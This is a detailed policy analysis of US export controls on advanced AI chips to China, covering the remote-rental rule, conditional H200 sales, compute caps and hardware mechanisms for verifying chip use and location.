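The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own AI chips and have a foreign factory make them, because BIS has reduced the ways a factory can show that such chips fall outside the controls. This affects some designers with no connection to China. Israeli companies, for example, cannot qualify as "authorized" designers under the new terms, so those without an existing approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight.

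### How much computing the threshold allows

At the 16-bit precision common in training, an H100 performs at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If 758 of them run at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days, they complete:

758 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations

Two models whose developers have published training details serve as comparisons. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active for each token. Using the common approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, released the same year, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The table shows how long each run would take on a cluster at the threshold and on the two reported rentals, assuming 40 percent of peak speed throughout and treating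 INF Tech's chips as B200s.

| | Aggregate TPP | Operations in 30 days | Time to train DeepSeek V3 | Time to train Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s (the threshold) | 12 million | 8 × 10²³ | 4 months | 4 years |
| INF Tech, 2,300 chips | 83 million | 5 × 10²⁴ | 18 days | 7 months |
| Tencent, 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 days | 33 days |

Tencent's rental is 45 times the threshold. It could perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting level in the 2023 US executive order, in less than three months, while a cluster at the threshold would need more than ten years.

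BIS says the rule applies at a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models. For training, the threshold is well below what a developer would need to compete with the leading models of 2026, which take far more compute than the two in the table. Experiments and failed attempts widen the gap. Egan and Heim estimate that development takes two to four times the compute of the final run, which would mean that a company just under the limit needs 8 to 17 months to produce another DeepSeek V3.

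Running a finished model or adapting an existing one takes much less compute than training a new one. A few hundred H100s can serve a model to many users, so the limit will apply to ordinary commercial services as well as large training runs. Supporters could defend the low limit as a safety margin, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute and because a company may rent from several unconnected providers. But BIS will have to review many rentals that pose little danger.

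### Data centers inside the United States

A Chinese company can still rent 15,000 B200s in Virginia without anyone needing a license under this rule. Section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, which the regulations define as changes within a foreign country. Chips that an American cloud company installs in the United States have not been exported, so none of these terms applies. National Law Review reads the text this way, and Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) also describes a control on data centers outside the United States. Who owns the data center makes no difference. If the same American provider installed the chips in Osaka for the same customer, its supplier would need a license.

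Some Chinese companies already rent from American providers. Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google, though he did not say where the machines were. The older limits on assisting weapons work still apply to these rentals, but without the identity checks that BIS proposed in 2024, American providers have no general duty to identify their foreign customers. The US government therefore requires less information about these rentals than about any others, although they are the ones it has the most power to stop.

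Lawler and the Select Committee see this as the same kind of loophole as the one in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act covers access to technology through cloud services, so it might give BIS the authority to close the loophole. Those who want to rent compute to China have reason to leave it open. If the rule persuades Chinese developers to move from Malaysia to Virginia, they will rent where American courts and agencies have full jurisdiction, much as RAND proposed. In the Carnegie essay, Tan thought Chinese companies avoided American data centers because of that jurisdiction, and the new rule makes avoiding them more expensive.

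### The dispute over legal authority

WilmerHale sees the new rule as a significant exception to BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing and doubts that the 2018 statute supports the whole rule. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law to control remote access. The bill has not passed, but BIS now claims much of that power.

BIS could reply that it is still regulating chips. Export controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with an item, and refusing to ship a chip because the buyer will use it to serve a Chinese company is one such control. The argument is strongest for new shipments. It is weaker when a data center already has the chips and only changes its customers, because BIS has to call a new rental contract a "transfer" of hardware that stays in the same rack. It is weakest for the 90-day deadline, which can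 apply to an operator that has made no new purchases or other changes. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not say which prohibition in the regulations those operators would violate without a license.

BIS also claims that some past rentals were illegal. It now interprets the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" from an excluded state to cover a data center if such a company bought the chips or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the total compute. Under this interpretation, suppliers may have been breaking the law for three years by equipping data centers that mainly served one Chinese tenant. BIS encourages the companies involved to report themselves, though Katten recommends that they talk to a lawyer first.

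Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable", and BIS's own record contains some evidence against them. According to Mondaq's summary, BIS warned in May 2025 that training AI models for Chinese companies on rented compute was a red flag. If most large rentals had already needed a license, exporters would have expected BIS to say so then. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) also concludes that the earlier rules arguably left remote access unrestricted. BIS's best evidence is the phrase "for an entity", which is broad enough to include a company when someone else buys the chips for its use. BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026 does not settle the matter because, according to Crowell & Moring, it dealt with foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and not with Chinese customers of data centers owned by others.

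The older control has no minimum size, so a data center with 200 H100s would fall under it if a Chinese company used 101 of them. The two controls overlap for large clusters. For example, both would apply if Tencent used most of the capacity at its Japanese provider's site.

### Industry costs and the case for restraint

The operators of foreign data centers have the most to lose. Many built new capacity in Southeast Asia for the long Chinese contracts that Tan described, and they now have 90 days to obtain a license or find other tenants. An operator that lost a contract like Tencent's would lose $1.2 billion in revenue, but because computing power is in demand, it might recover much of that by renting the chips to someone else.

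Compliance will also cost companies that have no Chinese customers. A German cloud provider has to show its chip supplier how it checks its customers, and the supplier has to keep the evidence. Katten tells lenders to ask about export controls before they finance a data center and to cover them in their loan agreements. A supplier that fails to get answers is presumed to know of any violation. It may therefore prefer to sell to large, well-documented providers, which would put small ones at a disadvantage.

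Tan's case for restraint, written for Carnegie, rests on what the United States might learn by hosting Chinese developers. The argument is weaker against the November rule because the rule restricts only foreign data centers, where American agencies have weaker legal powers. It would apply fully to a law that also restricted data centers in the United States.

BIS has largely addressed CSET's 2023 worry about foreign competitors by attaching the duty to the chips, so a Malaysian or Japanese provider that wants Nvidia hardware faces the same rule as an American one. The rule cannot cover providers that use Chinese chips, so much of its long-run effect will depend on how far those chips can replace Nvidia's.

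### Licensing as a form of conditional access

Case-by-case licensing could become a form of conditional access. BIS often attaches conditions to export licenses, and it could approve a rental on the terms that advocates of renting have proposed. A license might name the customer, cap the number of chips, require monthly usage reports and expire after a year. In January 2026, BIS required exporters of certain chips to China to verify that model weights would not go to undisclosed users. It could require the same verification for chips rented abroad, where an operator outside China controls the machines and can cut off the customer's access.

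The licenses for existing services would come closest to usage licenses. A data center would need one to keep serving a Chinese customer, so the license would permit the computing itself, and BIS could decline to renew it. Its terms would cover customers and security rather than the safety commitments in other proposals.

BIS may also refuse nearly everything. Case-by-case review gives an applicant no right to a license, and the officials who pushed for the rule wanted to cut off Chinese access. If BIS also reads the older control as treating a data center's main Chinese tenant like a Chinese buyer, any Chinese customer with more than half the compute would face a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review would then help only customers who share a site with larger non-Chinese users, and a dedicated cluster like the one Tencent rented would have little chance of a license.

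Private contracts may create some of the same conditions without BIS. Katten advises data center operators to make customers state what they will use the compute for, including any model training, and to reserve the right to audit customers and to suspend or terminate their service. An operator that follows this advice will have the right to cut off even customers below the threshold, though it will decide for itself when to do so.

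As of early December 2026, no license under the new control appears to be public. Since publishing the rule, BIS has mainly added instructions for the monthly reports on shipments to US-headquartered companies in the five countries. *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, BIS's front page, warns that the instructions may change. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, after which BIS will have 29 days to revise it before existing services need licenses.

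## The case for selling chips, freely or with conditions

BIS made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China outright ten months before it restricted rental abroad. Supporters of sales accept that selling chips gives less control than providing cloud access. They care more about who supplies the Chinese market, and they think export controls help Chinese chipmakers more than they hold back Chinese AI.

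### The arguments for selling

In August 2025, when the dispute was about Nvidia's H20, Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argued that Chinese companies that cannot buy enough American chips will turn to Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Huawei was already investing in AI, but a shortage caused by the US government would give it a larger market and a reason to invest more.

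Brookings also worried about Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, where Huawei sells large numbers of phones and other devices. It expects future AI services to run partly on such devices and partly in data centers, which would give countries with many Huawei devices a reason to choose Huawei for their data centers too. American chips are still good enough to outweigh this advantage, but if Huawei's chips caught up, the United States could lose those markets however well Nvidia did at home.

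This argument assumes that a lack of customers is holding Huawei back. If Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity instead, extra orders will not produce many more chips, and American sales will mostly add to China's total chip supply. Beijing can also create demand for Huawei by keeping Nvidia's chips out, as it has partly done in 2026.

Jensen Huang was the best-known advocate of sales until he resigned from Nvidia in November 2026. In April 2026 he told an interviewer that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia's interest in selling to China is partly about software. Developers program its chips with CUDA, its programming platform, and moving that work to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Nvidia listed the Chinese models Qwen, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and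 MiniMax among the leading open models that run on its hardware in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). If Chinese developers switched to Huawei, people elsewhere who use their models might have less reason to buy from Nvidia.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, made a similar argument for the Trump administration in January 2026, saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American ecosystem, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that H200 sales could slow China's push for independence in chips, and that the United States would keep its lead by holding back the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations.

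Another argument is that profits from China pay for research in the United States. This argument was stronger before the restrictions of 2025, when China provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of data center revenue of $107.6 billion. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), so it could have spent far more on research without any Chinese sales. In August it had also told investors that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, and that sales of its Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) were lowering its profit margin. The argument would be stronger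 in a slump, when Nvidia might have chips it could not sell elsewhere.

### Selling without conditions

Even Brookings would not sell China the most capable chips. Nvidia went further and asked to sell Blackwell chips there, but the administration never gave permission, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

If the purpose of selling chips is to keep Chinese customers from turning to Huawei, any condition that puts customers off works against it. A Chinese cloud company that has to give Washington a list of its users, and may lose its supply in the next trade dispute, has a good reason to order from Huawei as well.

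Less powerful chips already sell on something close to these terms. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at sticker price, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The card complies with the export controls and appears to need no license. That amount is more than ten times what Nvidia has earned from licensed chips in China since spring 2026, though it reflects orders at sticker price, not completed sales.

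Supporters of unconditional sales also have to argue that American control over the chips' use matters less than Huawei's growth, or that Chinese military users would get enough computing power anyway.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read and write its memory, which often limits how quickly it can run a finished model. An H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 (the same as an H100) and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. A B200 does not, because its TPP is about 36,000. The rule's summary also states that a chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, but the regulatory text does not include this requirement.

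Because the ceilings are fixed, the permitted chips fall further behind the best American ones every year. The H200 was one generation behind when President Trump approved it in December 2025 and two generations behind by November 2026.

Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200s for its data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. So does an exporter who wants to ship them straight from Taiwan to China, or a Chinese buyer who wants to transfer them to another company in China. The rule therefore makes it easier for a Chinese company to put chips in Shanghai than in Malaysia, even though American officials have more influence in Malaysia.

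An exporter must provide certifications with its application or commit to providing them before exporting the chips. The table lists the main ones.

| Condition | Who certifies it | Evidence | What follows a failure or breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip is below the two ceilings | The exporter, then an independent lab | Specifications, and lab tests on a sample from each shipment | Without the lab's confirmation, the exporter may not ship |
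| China and Macau get at most half as much of the product as the United States | The exporter | Shipment figures since the product's launch | Presumption of denial |
| Sales do not delay American orders or divert factory capacity | The exporter | Supporting data on supply | Presumption of denial |
| The buyer screens its remote users | The exporter, on information from the buyer | A description of the checks and a list of certain remote users | Presumption of denial beforehand; no specific penalty afterwards |
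| No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no barred users | The exporter | The exporter's confirmation | The same |
| The buyer's site is secure | The exporter, on information from the buyer | A description of the physical security | The same |

BIS measures the 50 percent cap in aggregate total processing performance (TPP) and applies it to each product separately. It counts American shipments from the day the product went on sale, so chips that American companies bought years ago still add to China's allowance. The cap could allow as many as 2 million H200 sales, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026).

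The supply condition looks harder to meet. An exporter has to show that its Chinese orders will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for American users. Nvidia restarted H200 production for China in March 2026, but in August it told investors it expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of its 2028 fiscal year.

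The testing lab must have its headquarters in the United States, run the tests there and have no financial stake in anyone involved in the sale. It chooses a sample from each batch and checks the chip's speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and connections to other chips. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another. The tests can show that a chip is no faster than the exporter claims, but showing how it is later used would take evidence from the chip itself.

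The barred users include military and military-intelligence organizations and companies on the Entity List, and the barred uses include nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. The buyer must also keep these users from reaching the chips over a network. The exporter obtains a description of how the buyer checks its customers and a list of intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent company based in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme assigned similar checks to American cloud companies. Under the sale conditions, a Chinese cloud company would have to refuse service to the Chinese military on Washington's behalf, and only the exporter would report to BIS.

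A buyer that rents out its chips makes two more promises about the models trained on them. It will not pass the weights to undisclosed users, and it will not give a barred user remote access to "any algorithm trained on the AI commodities". Under the second promise, the Chinese military could not use such a model over a network, even if the model ran on Huawei chips.

Both promises are hard to reconcile with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of its Qwen models. If it trained a Qwen model on licensed H200s and published the weights, it would be giving them to users it had not disclosed. Read literally, the rule forbids this without BIS's permission, but it does not mention open release.

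BIS plans to check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". Under general export law, an exporter who lies to BIS or violates a license can face prosecution and fines of up to twice the value of the sale. The US government has much less power over a buyer in China that breaks its promises. It can refuse further licenses, put the company on the Entity List or punish any part of the business within its reach, but it cannot switch off the chips or take them back.

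### Payments to the government

The Trump administration has also asked for a share of the revenue. Its August 2025 deal with Nvidia and AMD, another American chipmaker, set that share at 15 percent. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation to put the deal into effect (Fortune, 2025). According to TrendForce, Nvidia's H20 chip brought in only $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, so a 15 percent share would have been $7.5 million.

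For the H200, the administration raised the share to 25 percent and collects it as a tariff, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they go to the United States, where the government inspects them and charges the duty before they continue to China. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* notes that the chips have to pass through American territory for the government to take its share legally. The route also gives the testing labs access to the chips. If the government charged 25 percent of the full price of everything Nvidia sold under license in the quarter to October 2026, it collected about $600 million.

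The payment does not limit how the buyer uses the chips. The government collects it once, before delivery, and the amount is the same whether the buyer runs an online shop or designs missiles. It gives the government no right to inspect the buyer's data center or stop the buyer from using the chips. A high enough charge could reduce sales, but it would deter the buyers least willing to pay, and an army might not be among them. The payment also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that its security officials might refuse.

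### Capping China's computing power relative to America's

In April 2026, Phillips-Robins and Tan proposed a different limit in AI Frontiers. They took the administration's wish to export as given and asked how it could sell chips without losing the American lead in total computing power. They put that lead at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, based on each country's stock of AI chips weighted by each chip's effectiveness.

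The proposal limits the quality and number of chips. The United States would sell only chips that match the best China can make in commercial quantities, so American companies could compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers the benefit of faster American progress. It would also limit sales to keep the overall lead at about 8 or 9 to 1. The H200 would initially fail the quality test because it has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, the best Chinese chip at the time.

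Phillips-Robins and Tan think a cap at half of American purchases is too generous, especially if the government later applies it to better chips. Two million H200s would have the processing power of about 2.6 million 910Cs. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2025 ranged from the Trump administration's 200,000 to SemiAnalysis's 800,000. Even at the higher rate, Huawei would need more than three years to match the processing power of those H200s.

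Representative Moolenaar has proposed a stricter version, in which the government would approve exports only while the American lead was at least 10 to 1. The uncertainty range of current estimates includes 10 to 1, so it is unclear whether this rule would allow any sales.

A lower target has the same problem. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and wants to keep a lead of 8 to 1, which would allow China 12.5 units. If the true lead today is 9 to 1, China has 11.1 units and could buy another 1.4. If it is 12 to 1, China has 8.3 units and could buy another 4.2, three times as much. Moolenaar would have the intelligence agencies estimate the lead once a year. AI Frontiers points out that they are not set up for this kind of commercial research, and that one bad estimate could affect a year of orders for chips that last several years.

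Rented chips make China's computing power even harder to count. Phillips-Robins and Tan list domestic production, legal imports and smuggling among the things to estimate, but a cluster that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is not part of China's stock. A cap calculated without such clusters would be based on an overstated American lead and would allow too many sales.

A fixed ratio would also let China's total grow whenever America's does. It would preserve the American lead, but it would not stop China from training a model that is dangerous in itself or keep the chips away from the Chinese military.

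### Can the conditions work?

A critique from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the January rule incoherent and unenforceable. The rule's text partly supports both charges. BIS says the rule is meant to maintain American "technological superiority", yet it would let China buy a chip that Chinese companies cannot match, in half the quantity that the United States buys. The rule's stricter treatment of Chinese data centers abroad is also hard to explain on security grounds.

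Supporters could reply that the administration wants both a lead over China and customers for American companies, and that limited sales of older chips can serve both goals. This reply works only if sales are small enough. The charge of incoherence is strong at 2 million H200s but much weaker at 50,000. Because BIS reviews each application, it can stop approving sales well below the cap. The relative cap would turn that discretion into a stated limit tied to the American lead.

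The criticism that the rule is unenforceable applies mainly to its conditions on remote users, military use and model weights. BIS has to enforce those after the chips have reached China, using evidence that comes mostly from the buyer. It can enforce the ceilings, the lab tests and the cap before the chips leave the United States, using evidence from American companies that it can punish.

The best available reply is that a buyer who breaks the terms risks losing its next shipment. BIS could strengthen this threat by licensing chips in small batches and requiring a report on each batch before approving the next, though the rule does not require this. The threat weakens once a company has the chips it needs or can buy good Chinese ones. A relative cap would not help here, because it also works by controlling shipments.

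### What Nvidia has sold

Nvidia has sold far fewer chips than the rule would allow. In December 2025 it told Chinese customers that it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). By March 2026 it had received purchase orders but recorded no revenue from them. In May, Engadget reported that the Commerce Department had cleared 10 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each (750,000 in total), but Nvidia had still not delivered any.

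Deliveries began by the summer. In the quarter to July 26, H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue, or under $890 million. The following quarter's $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, and Nvidia has not said how much of it came from the H200. If all of it did, and Nvidia charged $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, it sold roughly 70,000 to 95,000 H200s that quarter.

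Fewer chips may have reached their users. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by early November, according to CNA, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval of large imports. Ten thousand H200s have a combined TPP of 158 million, 13 times the amount that now requires a license when a Chinese company rents it abroad.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company's licensed sales to China over the two quarters were below $3.3 billion, or less than $5,500 for each chip in Hong Kong. Chinese buyers were paying about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s in October, and about a third of that a year earlier. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of these chips as sales to China, or the two anonymous sources behind the figure may have overestimated the stock.

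On November 17, Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no revenue from data center chips in China.

The US government has not withdrawn its permission. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy and that he "wouldn't anticipate any change in the policy", according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. He also said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, World Journal's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變* reported.

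## The case for chips that prove how they are used

After an H200 reaches China, most of the evidence about its use comes from the buyer. Some engineers and policy researchers want the chip itself to supply that evidence. An excluded state could then hold advanced chips in its own data centers, as long as signed reports from the hardware showed that the owner kept to agreed limits.

Few people today propose giving China access to compute on the condition that the chips prove how they are used. Most work on such chips has a narrower purpose, such as catching smugglers, or a more distant one, such as verifying a treaty between rival powers. The strength of the case depends on which parts of the technology already work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

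### How attestation works

Attestation relies on digital signatures. A signer has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check one. On an AI chip, the process has four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key into the device. Nvidia fuses keys into each H100 during production, and it can vouch for the matching public key so that others can recognize a genuine chip.
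2. When the chip starts, it measures the software it loads. Measuring means computing a hash, a short number that works like a fingerprint. Changing one character of a program gives a completely different hash. The H100 also refuses to load firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) without a valid signature.
3. The verifier, who might work for the supplier or a government, sends the chip a random number. The chip puts this number and the hashes into a report and signs it. The random number prevents the owner from sending an old report.
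4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with a list of software it accepts. It also checks that the manufacturer has not revoked the key.

The AI chip's report covers its firmware and settings. The program that directs the training usually starts on an ordinary processor in the same server, so the verifier needs a report from that processor too. Intel's TDX, a security feature of its server processors, can in principle isolate a whole virtual machine that runs a training job.

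### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that a device with a recognized key signed those hashes after the verifier asked. If nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the measurement, it also proves that the device loaded the listed software. It does not show:

- what data the software processed, or what the finished model is for
- who gave the instructions
- where the device is
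- what the owner's other chips are doing
- whether the approved software has a flaw that lets someone change its behavior after it loads

The supplier can learn more if both sides agree on the software in advance. Suppose the approved training program stops after a set number of operations and records a hash of its training data. A verifier who has read the program and knows the program's hash can conclude from the signed report that the limit was in force. The company doesn't have to reveal its data or model weights. Ansari gives other possible uses, such as proving the result of a particular safety test or proving that a developer did not train on a prohibited dataset.

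This works well for a program that seldom changes, but AI developers rewrite their training code all the time. A verifier would have to approve every version, or approve only a small supervising layer and let the developer change the rest.

According to researchers whom Ansari cites, the protected mode on current chips also cannot yet handle work spread across several chips, although Nvidia has suggested that a later generation will. Large training runs use thousands of chips, so Ansari considers the technology better suited for now to limited checks on single chips.

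Yonadav Shavit, an AI researcher, has proposed checking training runs afterwards. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights and record its hash. Inspectors would later pick some chips, collect their records and test whether the training run the developer described could have produced those snapshots. They could repeat short stretches of the training on a cluster that both sides trust. Shavit leaves finding a secure and efficient way to do this to future research.

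### Checking where a chip is

A location check adds a time measurement to attestation. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by putting the key, or another device that can sign for the chip, near the server.

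The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that software-only location verification would be feasible and fairly cheap, at an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years, with a few dozen servers. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

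The most thorough comparison of ways to check a chip's location comes from CSET. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the comparison with two others. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals passed, while video calls, mailed-in chips, inventory software, satellite positioning and network maps failed. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise still wants inspections as a follow-up, because timed signals have serious limitations.

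A location check helps much less once the chip is legally in China. It places a chip only within tens to hundreds of miles, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not a company's data center from a military one in the same city. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, emphasizes that they reveal nothing about what a chip is computing. This is an advantage for an exporter worried about privacy, but a supplier who wants to limit how chips are used in an excluded state needs another mechanism.

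### Licenses that expire and limits on cluster size

Chip designers could build a usage license into the hardware. In a design by James Petrie, thousands of small security circuits are spread across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. Each circuit generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a message containing that number and an allowance of computing. The circuit checks the signature with a built-in public key and adds the allowance to its balance. Each computation reduces the balance, and when it reaches zero, the circuit disrupts the logic it controls and the chip stops working properly.

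The supplier can stop a chip without contacting it by withholding the next license, so an owner gains nothing by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Petrie's circuits would each need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would take about 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

Researchers at RAND described a milder scheme called offline licensing, in which a chip without a valid license falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which suggests that such licensing can work commercially, but enforcing it against an army with physical access to the chip is much harder.

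A different approach limits how fast chips can exchange data, and so how many can train a large model together. Under the "fixed set" proposal, each chip would communicate at full speed only with chips in a preapproved group. One version, from a BIS request for comments, would have capped traffic outside the group at 1 gigabyte a second. If chips in separate groups trained a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and exchanged one 16-bit number per parameter, each exchange would total 810 gigabytes and take over 13 minutes at that speed. Large training runs often need more than a hundred thousand such exchanges, which would take over two and a half years.

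The cap would not affect most smaller jobs, so a group could still run finished models or train modest ones. But developers are learning to train with fewer data exchanges. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but the trend makes a fixed bandwidth limit less useful each year. Nobody has published an analysis of which limit would stop the largest training runs while allowing scientific computing.

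### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposal by Petrie and colleagues, combine most of these functions. A second processor, the "guarantee processor", would sit with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, and everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through it. It could count operations, encrypt data, check licenses and enforce any rules the parties agreed on. The guarantees are flexible because the parties could update the rules after the chip shipped.

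If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys and could blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. During normal use, the processor would keep signed records of how much computing a model took, hashes of its training data, and the training methods used. If these records account for all the computing a chip could have done, they could also show what it was not used for, such as a hidden training run.

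The plan suits rivals because neither side would have to rely on the other's word. A buyer needs to know that the guarantee processor does only what the agreement allows, so Petrie and his colleagues recommend basing it on open designs that anyone can inspect. The supplier also needs to know that the owner has not removed the processor. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable for this, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections.

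Petrie and his colleagues also suggest that several governments could share control of the licenses. The voting rule would matter a great deal to an excluded state. If every government had to approve each license, Washington alone could still shut down the chips. Under majority rule it would need partners to do so, which would reduce American leverage and give a Chinese buyer less reason to fear losing its chips in a trade dispute.

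The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions may have to accept weaker security and simpler rules. High physical security "could take several years". Nobody has yet measured how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip by handling all its traffic.

### How mature the mechanisms are

Ansari gave each mechanism one of four ratings. "Currently deployable" means that a functional prototype or product exists, and "near-term" means that the remaining work is engineering. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

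| Mechanism | What the supplier would gain | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of AI workloads | Evidence of which software ran | Requires R&D at the standard a government would need |
| Location check by timed signals | The chip's approximate region | Near-term in software; requires R&D if built into tamper-resistant hardware |
| Counting operations on the chip | The amount of computing | Requires R&D |
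| Licenses that expire | The ability to stop the chip | Near-term on existing commercial security features; requires R&D against a hostile state |
| Limits on joining chips | A cap on the size of training runs | Speculative in the chip; near-term for limits on the surrounding network |
| FlexHEG | Records and enforcement of agreed rules | Requires R&D |
| Approval of training runs by several governments | Shared control | Speculative |

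Other assessments are similar. Barnett and colleagues gave on-chip mechanisms a low readiness rating in 2025 because they found no functional prototypes, but rated periodic inspections of data centers highly. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* limits its options to methods that governments could put in place within about a year.

Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip controls, and another 4 years to deploy them widely enough. If a company started at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. A supplier offering attested chips to an excluded state in 2027 could combine software reports, location checks and inspections, but could not provide reliable counting or an off switch that would withstand a hostile owner.

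### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require the simplest of these mechanisms. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting the diversion of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of that version.

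The committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose the "chip security mechanism" rather than prescribing timed signals. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit at the customer's site. The department would have one year after enactment to require a mechanism, using techniques feasible on the day of enactment. Within that year, it would also have to issue a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, or when there was evidence of tampering. It would assess more advanced mechanisms within two years of enactment and could require them within another two. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could come as late as December 2027 and the advanced one as late as December 2030.

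Rehman objects to the timetable and the audits. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic requirement, and "periodic" audits could give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrived. Random or short-notice visits would prevent that. The department could also act before the deadlines, which are only upper limits.

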